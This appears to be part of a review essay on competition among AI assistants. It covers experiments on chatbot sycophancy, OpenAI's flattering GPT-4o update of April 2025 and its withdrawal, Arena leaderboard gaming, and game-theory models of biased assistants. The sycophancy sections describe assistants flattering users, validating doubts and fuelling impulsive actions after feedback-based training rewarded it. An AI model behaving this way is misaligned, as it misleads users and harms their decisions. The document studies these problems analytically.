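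The information also seems to have been useful. On tasks with a correct answer, the baseline chatbot reduced the average error by 0.12 standard deviations. On tasks without one, closer agreement between people isn't necessarily an improvement, but participants did become more certain that they had made the right choice. The more sycophantic chatbot increased people's certainty further but reduced their errors by less. The difference in errors wasn't always statistically significant, but if it is real, a developer that chose between the two versions by measuring users' confidence would pick the less helpful one.

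By contrast, participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They could also ask for the same chatbot or a different one in a later conversation, and the researchers acted on this choice for a random 1% of participants. About 65% asked for the same one. The extra sycophancy lowered that share by 1.5 percentage points, but the evidence for this difference is weak.

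These penalties are small compared with the benefit of a better model. Participants, who didn't know which model they were using, rated GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful than GPT-4o and were more than five percentage points more likely to ask for it again. If the effects are additive, an extra-flattering GPT-5.2 would still be rated about 0.11 points more useful than an ordinary GPT-4o. A developer with the best model could therefore flatter users more than they like and still keep them.

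To see whether the baseline was typical, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Thirty-five were less one-sided than the baseline, and all 54 were less one-sided than the experiment's more sycophantic chatbot. One-sidedness has risen only slightly since 2024, and the rise could be due to chance. Even if it continued, models would take about ten years to become as one-sided as the more sycophantic chatbot.

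This comparison covers only first replies, mostly about impersonal decisions, so it could miss flattery that builds up over a long conversation. Still, it suggests that competition hasn't yet led developers to make their assistants as supportive as they could. In *AI Chatbots and Trust*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that nothing about generative AI makes chatbots sycophantic and that companies make them that way for profit. He is right that developers can adjust how sycophantic a chatbot is, as this experiment did with one sentence. But if more flattery always brought in more money, companies would have a reason to make their assistants much more flattering than Conlon and Schwardmann found them to be.

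### Why the results differ

The two experiments test different amounts of support. Cheng and colleagues compare approval with condemnation, while Conlon and Schwardmann compare a moderately supportive chatbot with a very supportive one. People may like some support but find additional support unhelpful.

Suppose people rate a chatbot that always condemns them 4.8 out of 7, one that mostly supports them but raises some objections 5.6, and one that always supports them 5.3. Whether an experiment showed a preference for flattery would then depend on the comparison, because the chatbot that always supports them scores 0.5 points higher than the one that always condemns them but 0.3 points lower than the one that raises some objections.

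If preferences look like this, developers competing for ratings would move towards the middle chatbot and stop there. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of validation users like best. They can't confirm this because they didn't test a chatbot less supportive than the baseline, which users might have liked even more. The level users like best also wouldn't necessarily be good for them, since someone deciding whether to apologise might need more criticism than they enjoy.

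The topic probably matters too. Someone deciding how to divide $3 with a stranger has little pride at stake, but someone who has fallen out with a friend may badly want to hear that the friend was at fault. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects on decisions that involve a person's identity or ego. They also cite a study by Rathje and colleagues on four divisive political issues, in which ordinary models had no effect on people's attitudes but models set up to be sycophantic or critical sometimes did.

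Participants in the decision experiment wanted AI help more often when a task had a correct answer and less often when it raised moral questions. If people made the same choices in everyday life, they would mostly consult assistants on tasks where flattery is least tempting. But nearly half of American adults under 30 have asked AI for relationship advice, according to a survey that Cheng and colleagues cite.

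The decision experiment also let everyone compare both chatbots, so they could notice that one raised fewer objections. Each person in the conflict experiments used only one adviser, and someone who has just received a pleasant reply can't easily judge what it left out. In the market, some people regularly use several assistants, but most rely on one.

### How users detect flattery

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines what people say about flattery on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana searched for 73 terms related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from July to December 2025.

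Praise that delayed the answer irritated many of these users. Others described more serious problems. One person with health anxiety wrote that ChatGPT supplied illness statistics without question and then offered more, which fed the worry. A founder who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up tested it with weak business ideas and found it supported them all.

Users invented several tests for flattery, including deliberately proposing a bad idea. Some pretended to be another person to see whether the assistant would take that person's side too. Some reworded a question and found that the answer reversed. Others gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, which sometimes criticised work that ChatGPT had praised.

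Comparing assistants in this way can let users judge a credence attribute for themselves, but only if a rival behaves differently and the user thinks to check. Users can more easily spot flattery when an assistant gushes than when it calmly justifies their behaviour. This may be why forum users complained of flattery while participants in the conflict experiments called an approving chatbot objective.

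Users' memories are less reliable evidence. One user wrote that the April version of GPT-4o was objective and that later versions became too agreeable, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that OpenAI withdrew its April update for excessive flattery.

Noshin and colleagues estimated that about 9.5% of the discussion they studied expressed serious concerns about sycophancy and about 1.4% dealt with addiction. They made these estimates by counting words, and their search terms had already selected people who were talking about the subject, so the figures don't show how common such concerns are among ChatGPT users.

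People dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought affirmation for emotional support, and Noshin and colleagues conclude that trying to eliminate sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. Yet forum users also said that isolated people and those with mental health problems were the most likely to become dependent on an assistant's praise. An assistant could comfort someone after an argument without telling them they were right, but a thumbs-up or a return visit doesn't show whether the user valued the comfort or the agreement.

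### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model try to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

OpenAI attributes this to a combination of changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

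Changes to training that seem harmless when tested separately can together lead an assistant to flatter users. Suppose, for illustration, that training gives a candid reply a total reward 0.4 points higher than a flattering one, and that each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.15. With any one change, the candid reply still leads by 0.25, so testing that change alone would reveal nothing alarming. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.05, and training starts to favour it.

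Before release, the small group of users in OpenAI's A/B tests also seemed to like the new version, and the company's standard evaluations were generally positive. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for model behaviour explicitly discouraged it.

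OpenAI released the assistant because data from users were favourable, even though a few employees felt vaguely uneasy about it. The company later described this decision as "the wrong call". It is the clearest documented case of a developer releasing a more flattering assistant because users appeared to prefer it.

The public reacted very differently. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas, and concern among AI experts and former executives. After monitoring early use and feedback for two days, OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April to reduce its sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

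The A/B tests and the complaints could both have been accurate. People in a test may enjoy praise for a few days before it starts to annoy them. Most users may also have liked the update while a minority found it alarming, and satisfied users rarely post about it. OpenAI hasn't published figures showing whether the average user's opinion changed between the test and the withdrawal.

OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help if users tire of flattery, but less so if they remain satisfied with bad advice or keep returning because they have become dependent on the assistant.

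OpenAI also promised to include sycophancy tests in its release process, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. The second promise matters more for competition, because it allows the company to reject a version that users prefer. A rival without such a rule could release a similar version and win those users, at least until they complained.

OpenAI did not mention competitors or cancelled subscriptions in either of its explanations. Fear of losing users may have contributed, but the documented pressure came from complaints. These complaints were also unusually easy to act on, because the fault was obvious and OpenAI still had the previous version.

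### Which users got their way

The dispute over GPT-4o's removal began four months later. The table lists OpenAI's main decisions in chronological order, based on the company's own account for April 2025 and the studies by Lai and Wu for later events.

| Date | OpenAI's decision | What preceded it | Effect on users' wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24–25 April 2025 | Releases the flattering update | Good A/B results, despite some testers' doubts | Follows the apparent preference of users in the tests |
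| 27–29 April 2025 | Changes the model's instructions, then withdraws the update | Public complaints and two days of monitoring | Grants what critics of the update wanted |
| 6–7 August 2025 | Replaces GPT-4o with GPT-5 for most users | The launch of the newer model | Overrides people who preferred GPT-4o |
| Within days, August 2025 | Restores GPT-4o as an option | Petitions and posts | Grants the protesters' main demand |
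| 13 February 2026 | Retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | About six months as an option | Refuses people who wanted to keep it |

Usage data helped the April update reach the public, and complaints preceded both reversals. In April, people complained that GPT-4o had become too agreeable, while in August many complained about losing a model that they found warm or that suited their work.

The August protesters may not have been asking for flattery. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update months earlier, so they wanted a different version back. Someone can value a familiar manner, or a model that has learned to help with their novel, without wanting constant praise.

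They were probably also unlike the average user. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o when they didn't know which one they were using. A three-minute chat about investments can't reproduce a relationship built over a year, but the result suggests that most people had little reason to object to a newer model for ordinary tasks.

This helps explain how OpenAI could refuse the protesters in the end. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to figures that Conlon and Schwardmann cite. If one in a thousand had depended on GPT-4o, that would have been 900,000 people, enough to organise a large protest. But if all of them had left, ChatGPT would have lost only 0.1% of its users.

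Even between GPT-4o's restoration and its retirement, people who had chosen it for emotional support couldn't be sure of talking to it when they most wanted to, because ChatGPT could switch models during an emotional conversation.

After the April update, OpenAI acknowledged that a single default personality couldn't suit everyone, and it planned to let users choose among several. People who dislike praise could then avoid an assistant tuned for those who enjoy it. But a user who picks the warmest personality for company one evening may still be using it the next day when asking whether to apologise to a friend.

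## Public rankings and whether competing models become alike

OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o compared versions of its own assistant. A developer can compare a model with its competitors by entering it in Arena, a public ranking that began in 2023 as an academic project. A high position is also good advertising. Hays, Li and colleagues note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) that consumers, investors and technology companies treat such rankings as credible evidence of quality.

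A shared ranking gives every developer a reason to improve whatever voters notice. It could also lead them all to build much the same model. Users could then switch easily but would find little difference.

### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Because the names are hidden, a famous brand gives a model little advantage.

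Arena can't simply rank models by how often they win, because a model that mostly faced weak opponents would look too strong. Instead it fits the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes, which takes the strength of each opponent into account. Two models that have never met can still be compared through opponents they have in common. Arena then converts each model's estimated strength to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess:

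Arena score = 1,000 + (400 / ln 10) × estimated strength

A lead of 100 points means a win rate of 64%, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. In March 2026, Hays and colleagues reported that the first-ranked model had a 58% win rate against the twentieth. This corresponds to a lead of:

400 × log10(0.58 / 0.42) ≈ 56 points

The twentieth-ranked model was 56 points behind the leader, so voters would choose it over the leader about 42% of the time. Neighbouring models in the top twenty were only about three points apart on average.

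Chance can easily produce differences of that size. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that puts the standard error of a score at about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes. After 3,000 votes this is 6.3 points, so a score could easily be 12 or 13 points too high or too low, or about four places. Arena's rules of April 2026 allow it to list a model after 1,000 votes, though it usually collects more. After 1,000 votes, a score could easily be off by about 22 points in either direction, or seven places.

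The ranking also depends on who votes and what they ask. Singh and colleagues say that software developers are overrepresented among Arena's users, and cite an analysis of 33,000 Arena samples in which dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Voters judge answers as soon as they read them, so their votes have the same weakness as other immediate ratings.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

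Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names and presents this as a way for the public to influence which version a company releases.

Singh and colleagues asked the anonymous models who had made them, and attributed 27 private versions to Meta and ten to Google between January and March 2025, when Meta was preparing to release its Llama 4 models. The counts are approximate because models don't always identify their maker correctly. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

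Arena published scores only for models that were available to the public. A developer could therefore test many versions, release the one with the highest score, and keep the other scores private. The highest of many scores tends to be too high, because the winning version has usually had some luck with its voters. For N versions, Singh and colleagues estimate the gain as:

gain ≈ √(spread in true quality² + standard error²) × √(2 ln N)

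If a developer tests 50 identical copies with 3,000 votes each, the formula gives a gain of about 18 points, all of it due to luck. If the versions' true scores instead have a standard deviation of 20 points, the gain is about 56 points. The formula somewhat overestimates the gain for 50 versions, but it shows how much the result depends on the assumed differences between versions.

Arena disagrees with Singh and colleagues about how large the gain is in practice. Singh and colleagues report in their summary of findings that testing ten versions raised the highest simulated score by about 100 points, but their description of the simulation gives about 50 points for twenty versions. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily. It put the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to zero as new votes came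 in.

Arena's estimate is much closer to the result for identical copies, where the gain comes only from luck. When versions really differ, most of the gain remains after new votes come in. In the example with a standard deviation of 20 points, about nine-tenths of the gain comes from real differences in how much voters like the versions.

Arena considers this a benefit because a good test should help developers find their best model. That is true if the winning version is more accurate, but if it won because it was more flattering, the developer would have selected for a poor proxy for quality, and the new votes would favor that version just as reliably.

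Singh and colleagues also entered more than one version of a model themselves. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena pointed out that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores were not evidence of a real difference. But a reader who looked only at the order would have thought one copy was clearly better. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them, and their margins of error also overlapped.

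### The Llama 4 case and Arena's new rules

In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta had labelled the model experimental, but many people assumed it was the one Meta had released. The public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the answers that had won votes.

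Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the model, added the public version to the ranking, and changed its rules.

This case differs from lucky scores because the experimental model may well have deserved its rank by Arena's measure. Meta had apparently found a style that voters liked, then released a model without it. Users who chose Llama 4 because of the ranking got a different model from the one that was ranked.

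Arena's rules of April 2026 address both problems. If a developer tested a model anonymously, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. A developer that launches a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Arena also keeps a public list of models it has retired from voting.

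Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by permanently publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting how many versions a developer could test, for example to three at a time. The 2026 rules still let developers test several versions, receive the results privately, and withdraw a version before testing ends. New votes should remove most of the luck from the published score, but developers can still use Arena to find the style that voters like best.

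Private tests also supply training data, because Arena shares conversations from them with the developer. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Larger developers could therefore learn more about what voters ask and prefer. Some of this knowledge stays useful from month to month, since 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts reappeared word for word in January.

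To measure the value of such data, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on different mixtures. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. GPT-4o judged its answers against those of a Llama model. They also tested each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
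|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate on a fixed set of prompts judged by a language model, but it didn't improve general knowledge. Arena objected that this test is not the same as its live ranking, so the result doesn't show that a model's Arena score would rise as much. Doing better on Arena's prompts isn't necessarily bad for users, since people did ask those questions. But the experiment shows that a model can improve a great deal on the kind of prompt a ranking uses without improving on other tasks.

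### Entering near-copies, and a remedy

Even if developers had to make every entry public, they could gain by entering the same model more than once. Hays and colleagues compare an extra copy to a lottery ticket, because each copy gets its own random set of votes and the developer benefits from whichever does best. The copy also competes with every other model, including the original, but they prove that with enough models and votes, the extra chance of winning outweighs this added competition. The result applies to any model that has a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first on a list its developer cares about, such as a ranking of open-weight models.

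If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead of one, there are 14 entries. That developer's chance rises to 5/14, or about 36%, and each other developer's chance falls to about 7%.

Hays and colleagues estimated the effect on Arena by simulating new votes, treating its published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. One extra copy moved some models up by seven places or more. The gains were larger in categories such as coding, where each pair of models had 30 votes or fewer.

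Their remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each developer to rank its own models when it enters them. Arena would then lower some scores so that no model scored higher than one its developer had ranked above it. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model whose true score is 1,500, and by luck one scores 1,510 and the other 1,490.

| Which copy is lucky | Score of the developer's first choice | Score of its second choice | Best score now | Best score under the remedy |
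|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 1,510 | 1,490 | 1,510 | 1,510 |
| Second choice | 1,490 | 1,510 | 1,510 | 1,490 |

The developer's best score is always 1,510 under the present system. The remedy lowers it to an average of 1,500, the same as for a single copy, because the developer has to choose its winner before the votes come in. The remedy doesn't require Arena to know which models are copies, which would be hard to establish when developers keep their weights private.

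Developers might not rank their models honestly, though. A company with a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open one might hope to top the open-weight list. If it ranks the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model would also lower the open one's score, so the company could protect the open model by ranking it first. Hays and colleagues suggest correcting scores separately within each list, so that a closed model couldn't affect the open-weight ranking. If a developer is unsure which of its models is better, they suggest ignoring its order wherever there are enough votes to tell.

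Arena's rules of April 2026 don't ask developers to rank their own models. The remedy also wouldn't address a company designing a model specifically to please voters, since that model would differ from the company's others.

### Correcting for length and style

Voters may favour answers that are longer or have more headings and bullet points, even when the content is no better. A ranking can allow for this by adding the difference in length to the formula that predicts each vote:

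P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + g × difference in length)

The number g measures how much extra length helps. Because each model's answers vary in length from prompt to prompt, a statistician can estimate g from the votes by checking whether the same model wins more often when it writes more. The formula can also include separate terms for headings, lists and bold type.

Suppose model A usually writes twice as much as model B and beats it 60% of the time, a lead of 70 points. If doubling an answer's length is worth 50 points, A's lead after correcting for length is only 20 points, or a win rate of 53%. When 56 points separate first place from twentieth, a 50-point correction could drop A by more than a dozen places if its closest competitors write short answers. Developers would then have less reason to make answers longer just to climb the ranking.

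The correction can go too far. Some answers are longer because they include a step the user needed, and the formula can't fully separate useful detail from padding. It also estimates which model voters would prefer if both wrote equally long answers, while actual users have to read answers of whatever length the model gives them. And it covers only the features somebody has chosen to measure, so a term for length wouldn't remove the benefit of flattery, or of emoji like those in Meta's experimental model.

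### When a shared target produces different models

If all developers pursue the same score, it seems natural to expect their models to become alike. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, show that this depends on what each developer is good at. In their model, developers divide their investment among several capabilities, and each tries to maximise:

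average win rate against rivals − cost of investment

The win rate is a weighted average over the capabilities. Improving one capability brings diminishing returns, and some developers get more from the same investment than others.

Their simplest example of specialisation has two developers and two equally weighted capabilities, say coding and writing. A developer's score in each is its efficiency multiplied by ln(1 + investment). The first developer has an efficiency of 1 in coding and 1/4 in writing, and the second has the reverse. Each unit of investment costs the equivalent of 1/18 of the total win rate.

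In equilibrium, the first developer invests one unit in coding and nothing in writing, while the second does the opposite. The first developer's coding score is then ln 2, or 0.69, and the second developer's is zero, so the first wins two-thirds of coding comparisons and loses two-thirds of writing ones. A little more investment in coding would raise its overall win rate by 1/18 per unit, which equals the cost. A little investment in writing would raise it by 1/36 per unit, half the cost. The second developer faces the same returns with coding and writing swapped, so neither has a reason to change.

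Now suppose both developers have an efficiency of 1 in both capabilities. In the equilibrium where they behave alike, each invests 1.25 units in coding and 1.25 in writing, and the two models are identical. In cases between these two, specialisation remains stable as long as each developer is at most half as efficient in its rival's speciality as in its own.

In both cases, each developer wins half of its comparisons, so an overall ranking would show a tie. Users would have a real choice only in the first case, but they would have to look at separate scores for coding and writing to find out.

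Developers with very different methods can also end up with similar models. In another of the paper's examples, one of two capabilities counts for 65% of the win rate. Two developers make different kinds of investment, but both end up with models that are strong in that capability and very weak in the other. Whoever decides how much each capability counts therefore influences what developers build.

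### A crowded field with lasting strengths

Raman and colleagues then looked for these patterns in Arena's scores from March 2024 to September 2026, which cover 422 models from 59 organisations. They used eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. For each developer's top model, they removed the effects of overall strength and category difficulty, leaving a profile of what the developer was relatively good and bad at.

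The developers didn't share a common profile. On a scale where 1 means identical profiles and −1 means opposite ones, their average similarity was −0.048, almost the same as the −0.051 produced by shuffling the developers at random. However, some groups of developers had similar profiles. Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations, and weaker in coding and mathematics. OpenAI's and Anthropic's were relatively strong at following instructions and handling long prompts.

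Twenty-nine of the 104 combinations of developer and category either stayed above expectations or stayed below them in every quarter, while the other 75 switched at least once. Subtracting a model's average always leaves some categories above it and others below, so the method finds relative strengths even when the differences are small. The size of the differences is therefore more informative. The differences grew at first, then shrank, so developers have recently become less specialised.

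One reason may be that developers work on their weaknesses. When a developer replaced its top model, it tended to improve more in categories where it had been further behind the best rival. Each additional 10 points of deficit went with about 4.8 points more improvement. The pattern held for ten of the 12 developers with enough releases to study. An unlucky low score can look like a weakness that the developer then fixed, because the next score will probably be higher anyway, but correcting for this barely changed the estimate.

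The field also became much more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's advantage over the tenth-ranked model fell by 53%, over the twentieth by 61%, and over the fiftieth by 66%. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader grew by a factor of 2.4.

Raman and colleagues compared this with the use of models on OpenRouter, the marketplace for software builders discussed earlier. They calculated an effective number of developers, which equals the actual number if all have equal shares of use and is lower if a few dominate. Four developers with 25% each count as four, but one with 70% and three with 10% each count as about 1.9. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers rose 2.7-fold and the effective number of models rose 2.4-fold.

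By Arena's measure, leading models have become easier to replace with one another, though one may still be clearly better for a particular kind of work. The improvement in weak categories looks like a response to users, but Raman and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that rankings caused it. Developers might have improved their coding scores because customers were asking for better programs, or because the same training methods became available to everyone. Software that selects models automatically may also partly explain why use on OpenRouter is more widely spread.

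Arena's categories mostly describe types of tasks. They can show that two models differ in mathematics, but not whether both flatter users, miss the same facts or suggest the same plot for a story.

### Similar answers from different models

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, and that this threatens human creativity in the long term. In its best-known example, many models' answers to the request "Write a metaphor involving time" supposedly fell into just two groups.

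In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this claim. They labelled each answer by what it compared time to, and also grouped the answers using several statistical methods. None of the results supported describing the answers as two groups.

They also criticised the broader claim for relying on a comparison between answers to one prompt and answers to unrelated prompts. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a soup recipe, even if two people wrote them independently. Much of the reported similarity therefore came from answering the same question. Some similarity remained after the researchers allowed for this, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. Prompts that asked for variety reliably made the measured answers more diverse, so users may be able to get some of that variety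 themselves.

Preference-based fine-tuning gives a reason to expect some similarity, because it amplifies majority preferences. In the earlier poem example, 60% of judges preferred flattery, but about 98% of the trained model's replies were flattering. If two rival developers trained on judges with the same split, a user who showed the poem to both assistants would get one flattering and one blunt reply only about 3% of the time, compared with 48% if each assistant matched the judges' split. Two developers could therefore produce nearly identical behaviour without copying each other, by training on the preferences of similar people.

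If competing models became alike, a second opinion from a rival assistant would be much less useful, and users who left one assistant over a fault would find the same fault in the next, as in Hirschman's account of circulating customers.

### Rewarding variety

According to Raman and colleagues, Donahue and Raghavan's *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (2026) finds that rankings based on the standard win rate can push developers towards similar models, while certain weighted win rates encourage them to specialise.

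Suppose 60 of 100 voters like short answers and 40 like thorough ones, and two existing models both give short answers. A third model would win 50% of comparisons if it also gave short answers, because it would tie with its rivals, but only 40% if it gave thorough ones. Its developer therefore chooses short answers, and the 40 voters who like thorough ones still have no model that gives them.

Counting votes from people whom no existing model suits as double could change this. Thorough answers would earn 80 points (40 × 2), while short answers would earn 70, from half of the 60 ordinary votes and half of the 40 double ones. The developer would then do better by serving the neglected group. However, the organisers would have to know which voters are poorly served, and developers or voters might try to exploit the extra weight.

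Users can also create demand for variety by competing with one another. In *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, Raghavan (2024) models people who use AI to produce content and then compete for customers or attention. They want something their rivals don't have, so competitive markets in his analysis favor diverse AI models. He concludes that similarity caused by generative AI is unlikely to last in such markets.

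A model can do well when tested alone and still provide little value to users who compete with each other. If every café on a street asks the same assistant for a slogan and gets the same excellent one, the slogan won't help any of them stand out. Some cafés would do better with an assistant whose slogans were slightly worse but different.

This incentive is much weaker when users aren't competing with each other. Someone asking how to treat a burn loses nothing if a neighbour gets the same good answer, and would want every assistant to give it. Even for slogans, Arena's voters would have trouble rewarding variety, because each voter sees only one answer from each model and can't tell how many other people got the same one.

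## What game theory shows about competition and users' welfare

Variety among assistants may also protect users from developers with interests of their own. An assistant sponsored by a drug company might steer a doctor towards that company's drugs. But if she can also consult assistants sponsored by rival companies, the biases may cancel out.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to prove that, under certain conditions, a user with several biased assistants does about as well as she would with one that fully shared her aims. This is probably the strongest theoretical case for competition between assistants. Models with different assumptions are less encouraging, and in some, improvements in the technology leave users in a competitive market worse off.

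### A market of biased advisers

The model has one user and several providers, the companies that offer assistants. The user chooses an action, such as which drug to prescribe, and its value depends on facts she doesn't fully know, such as what is wrong with the patient. The providers have evidence about those facts. They also care which action she takes, whether or not she used their assistant. For example, a drug company profits when a doctor prescribes its drug, no matter who recommended it.

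The game proceeds in four steps:

1. All the providers simultaneously commit to a conversation rule, which fixes how their assistant will reply at any point in a conversation. This represents training a model and releasing it.

2. The user learns what the rules are, for example from experience, and decides how to question the assistants and act on their answers.

3. Chance determines the facts of the case, and the user and the providers each see their own evidence.

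4. The user talks to the assistants for a fixed number of rounds and then acts. She and all the providers receive whatever her action is worth to them.

The main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' aims comes close to the user's. Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of action a when the facts are y, and let U₁, U₂ and so on be its value to each provider. For every action and every set of facts:

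|w₁U₁(a, y) + w₂U₂(a, y) + … + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

The weights w are nonnegative and add up to 1, c is a constant, and ε is the largest error. All values lie between 0 and 1. No single provider has to want what the user wants, and nobody has to know the weights, as long as suitable ones exist.

The condition could hold because the providers' commercial interests conflict, as with rival drug companies. Or it could hold because every developer tries to match the user's aims and misses in a different, random direction. Those errors would average out with enough developers, and Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many. With ten actions and ten possible sets of facts, 415 developers would give a 95% chance of keeping the error below 0.1. Fewer may be enough, especially if some deserve more weight than others. But real developers train on similar data, so their errors are unlikely to be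 independent.

### Why honesty can pay

Suppose there are two drugs, A and B. Half of a doctor's patients need A, which is worth 0.6 to them, while B is worth 0.5. For the other half, the values are reversed. The doctor can't tell the two groups apart, but both providers can. Provider 1 makes drug A and Provider 2 makes drug B. Each adds 0.2 to the value of its own drug and subtracts 0.2 from the value of its rival's. For a patient who needs A, the values are:

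| Drug | Value to the patient | Value to Provider 1 | Value to Provider 2 | Average of the providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Provider 2 ranks the drugs wrongly, but the average of the two providers' values exactly matches the patient's. For a patient who needs B, Provider 1 ranks the drugs wrongly, and the average again matches the patient's exactly. The condition therefore holds with equal weights and no error.

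Suppose the doctor picks one assistant and follows its advice. If both assistants always recommend their sponsor's drug, she has no reason to prefer either. If she picks Provider 1's, her patients get the right drug half the time, for an average value of 0.55, while Provider 1 gets 0.75 and Provider 2 gets 0.35.

Provider 2 can gain by being a little more honest. Suppose its assistant recommends A to 20% of the patients who need A, and B to everyone else. Patients then average 0.56, so the doctor switches, and Provider 2's value rises from 0.35 to 0.72. Provider 1 can win her back by being honest with 40% of the patients who need its rival's drug, and so on.

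| Patients needing the rival's drug who hear the truth | Average value to patients | Value to the chosen provider | Value to the other provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The provider that the doctor didn't choose always gains by making its assistant slightly more honest than its rival's, much as a shop gains by undercutting a competitor's price. This stops only when both assistants are completely honest.

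In every row, the two providers' values add up to twice the patients' value, so if more honest advice would help patients, it would also help at least one provider. The general proof uses the same reasoning. Suppose that in some equilibrium the user does worse than she would with a fully aligned assistant. Any provider could have offered her that assistant, and she would have chosen it. In equilibrium no provider can gain by changing its rule, so the weighted average of the providers' values wouldn't have risen. But that average matches the user's own value, so she wouldn't have gained either, which contradicts the assumption. If the match has an error of ε, she can lose up to 2ε, because the argument uses the approximation twice.

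This works only if the providers take account of each other. Collina and colleagues show this with a courtroom example. A judge values a correct verdict at 2 and a wrong one at 1, and two-thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor benefits only from convictions and the defence lawyer only from acquittals, but each benefits more when that verdict is correct. Their values add up exactly to the judge's.

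If both lawyers act as though the judge heard nobody else, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because she would convict anyway. The defence lawyer vouches for all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones, which creates just enough doubt for her to acquit everyone he vouches for. The judge's average is then about 1.67 instead of 2, even though she listened to both sides. Once the prosecutor realises this, he can double his own average, from 2/3 to 4/3, by revealing who is guilty. A user who asks several assistants for their opinion therefore can't count on getting the full truth unless their developers are responding to one another.

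### What the guarantees require

Collina and colleagues prove three main theorems, all of which assume that the weighted average of providers' aims is close to the user's. The theorems differ in how the user behaves and in their other assumptions.

| How the user behaves | Further assumption | What she gets in any equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Consults every assistant and makes the best possible use of the answers | A fully aligned assistant could teach her the best action | Within 2ε of what that assistant would give her |
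| Consults every assistant, reports her beliefs honestly and usually picks the best action | Her evidence and the providers' evidence overlap in a certain way | Close to the best possible result, minus several errors |
| Tests every assistant, then uses only the best one | None | Within 2ε of what a fully aligned assistant would give her |

One theorem allows for human error by assuming that the user usually, but not always, picks the best action. Her chance of choosing an action is proportional to e^(λ × its expected value), so a higher λ means fewer mistakes. These mistakes lower her expected value by at most ln(number of actions)/λ, or about 0.05 with ten actions and a λ of 50. The overlap assumption means, roughly, that her own evidence becomes less useful once she learns the providers' evidence, as when she and the providers have noisy readings of the same thing.

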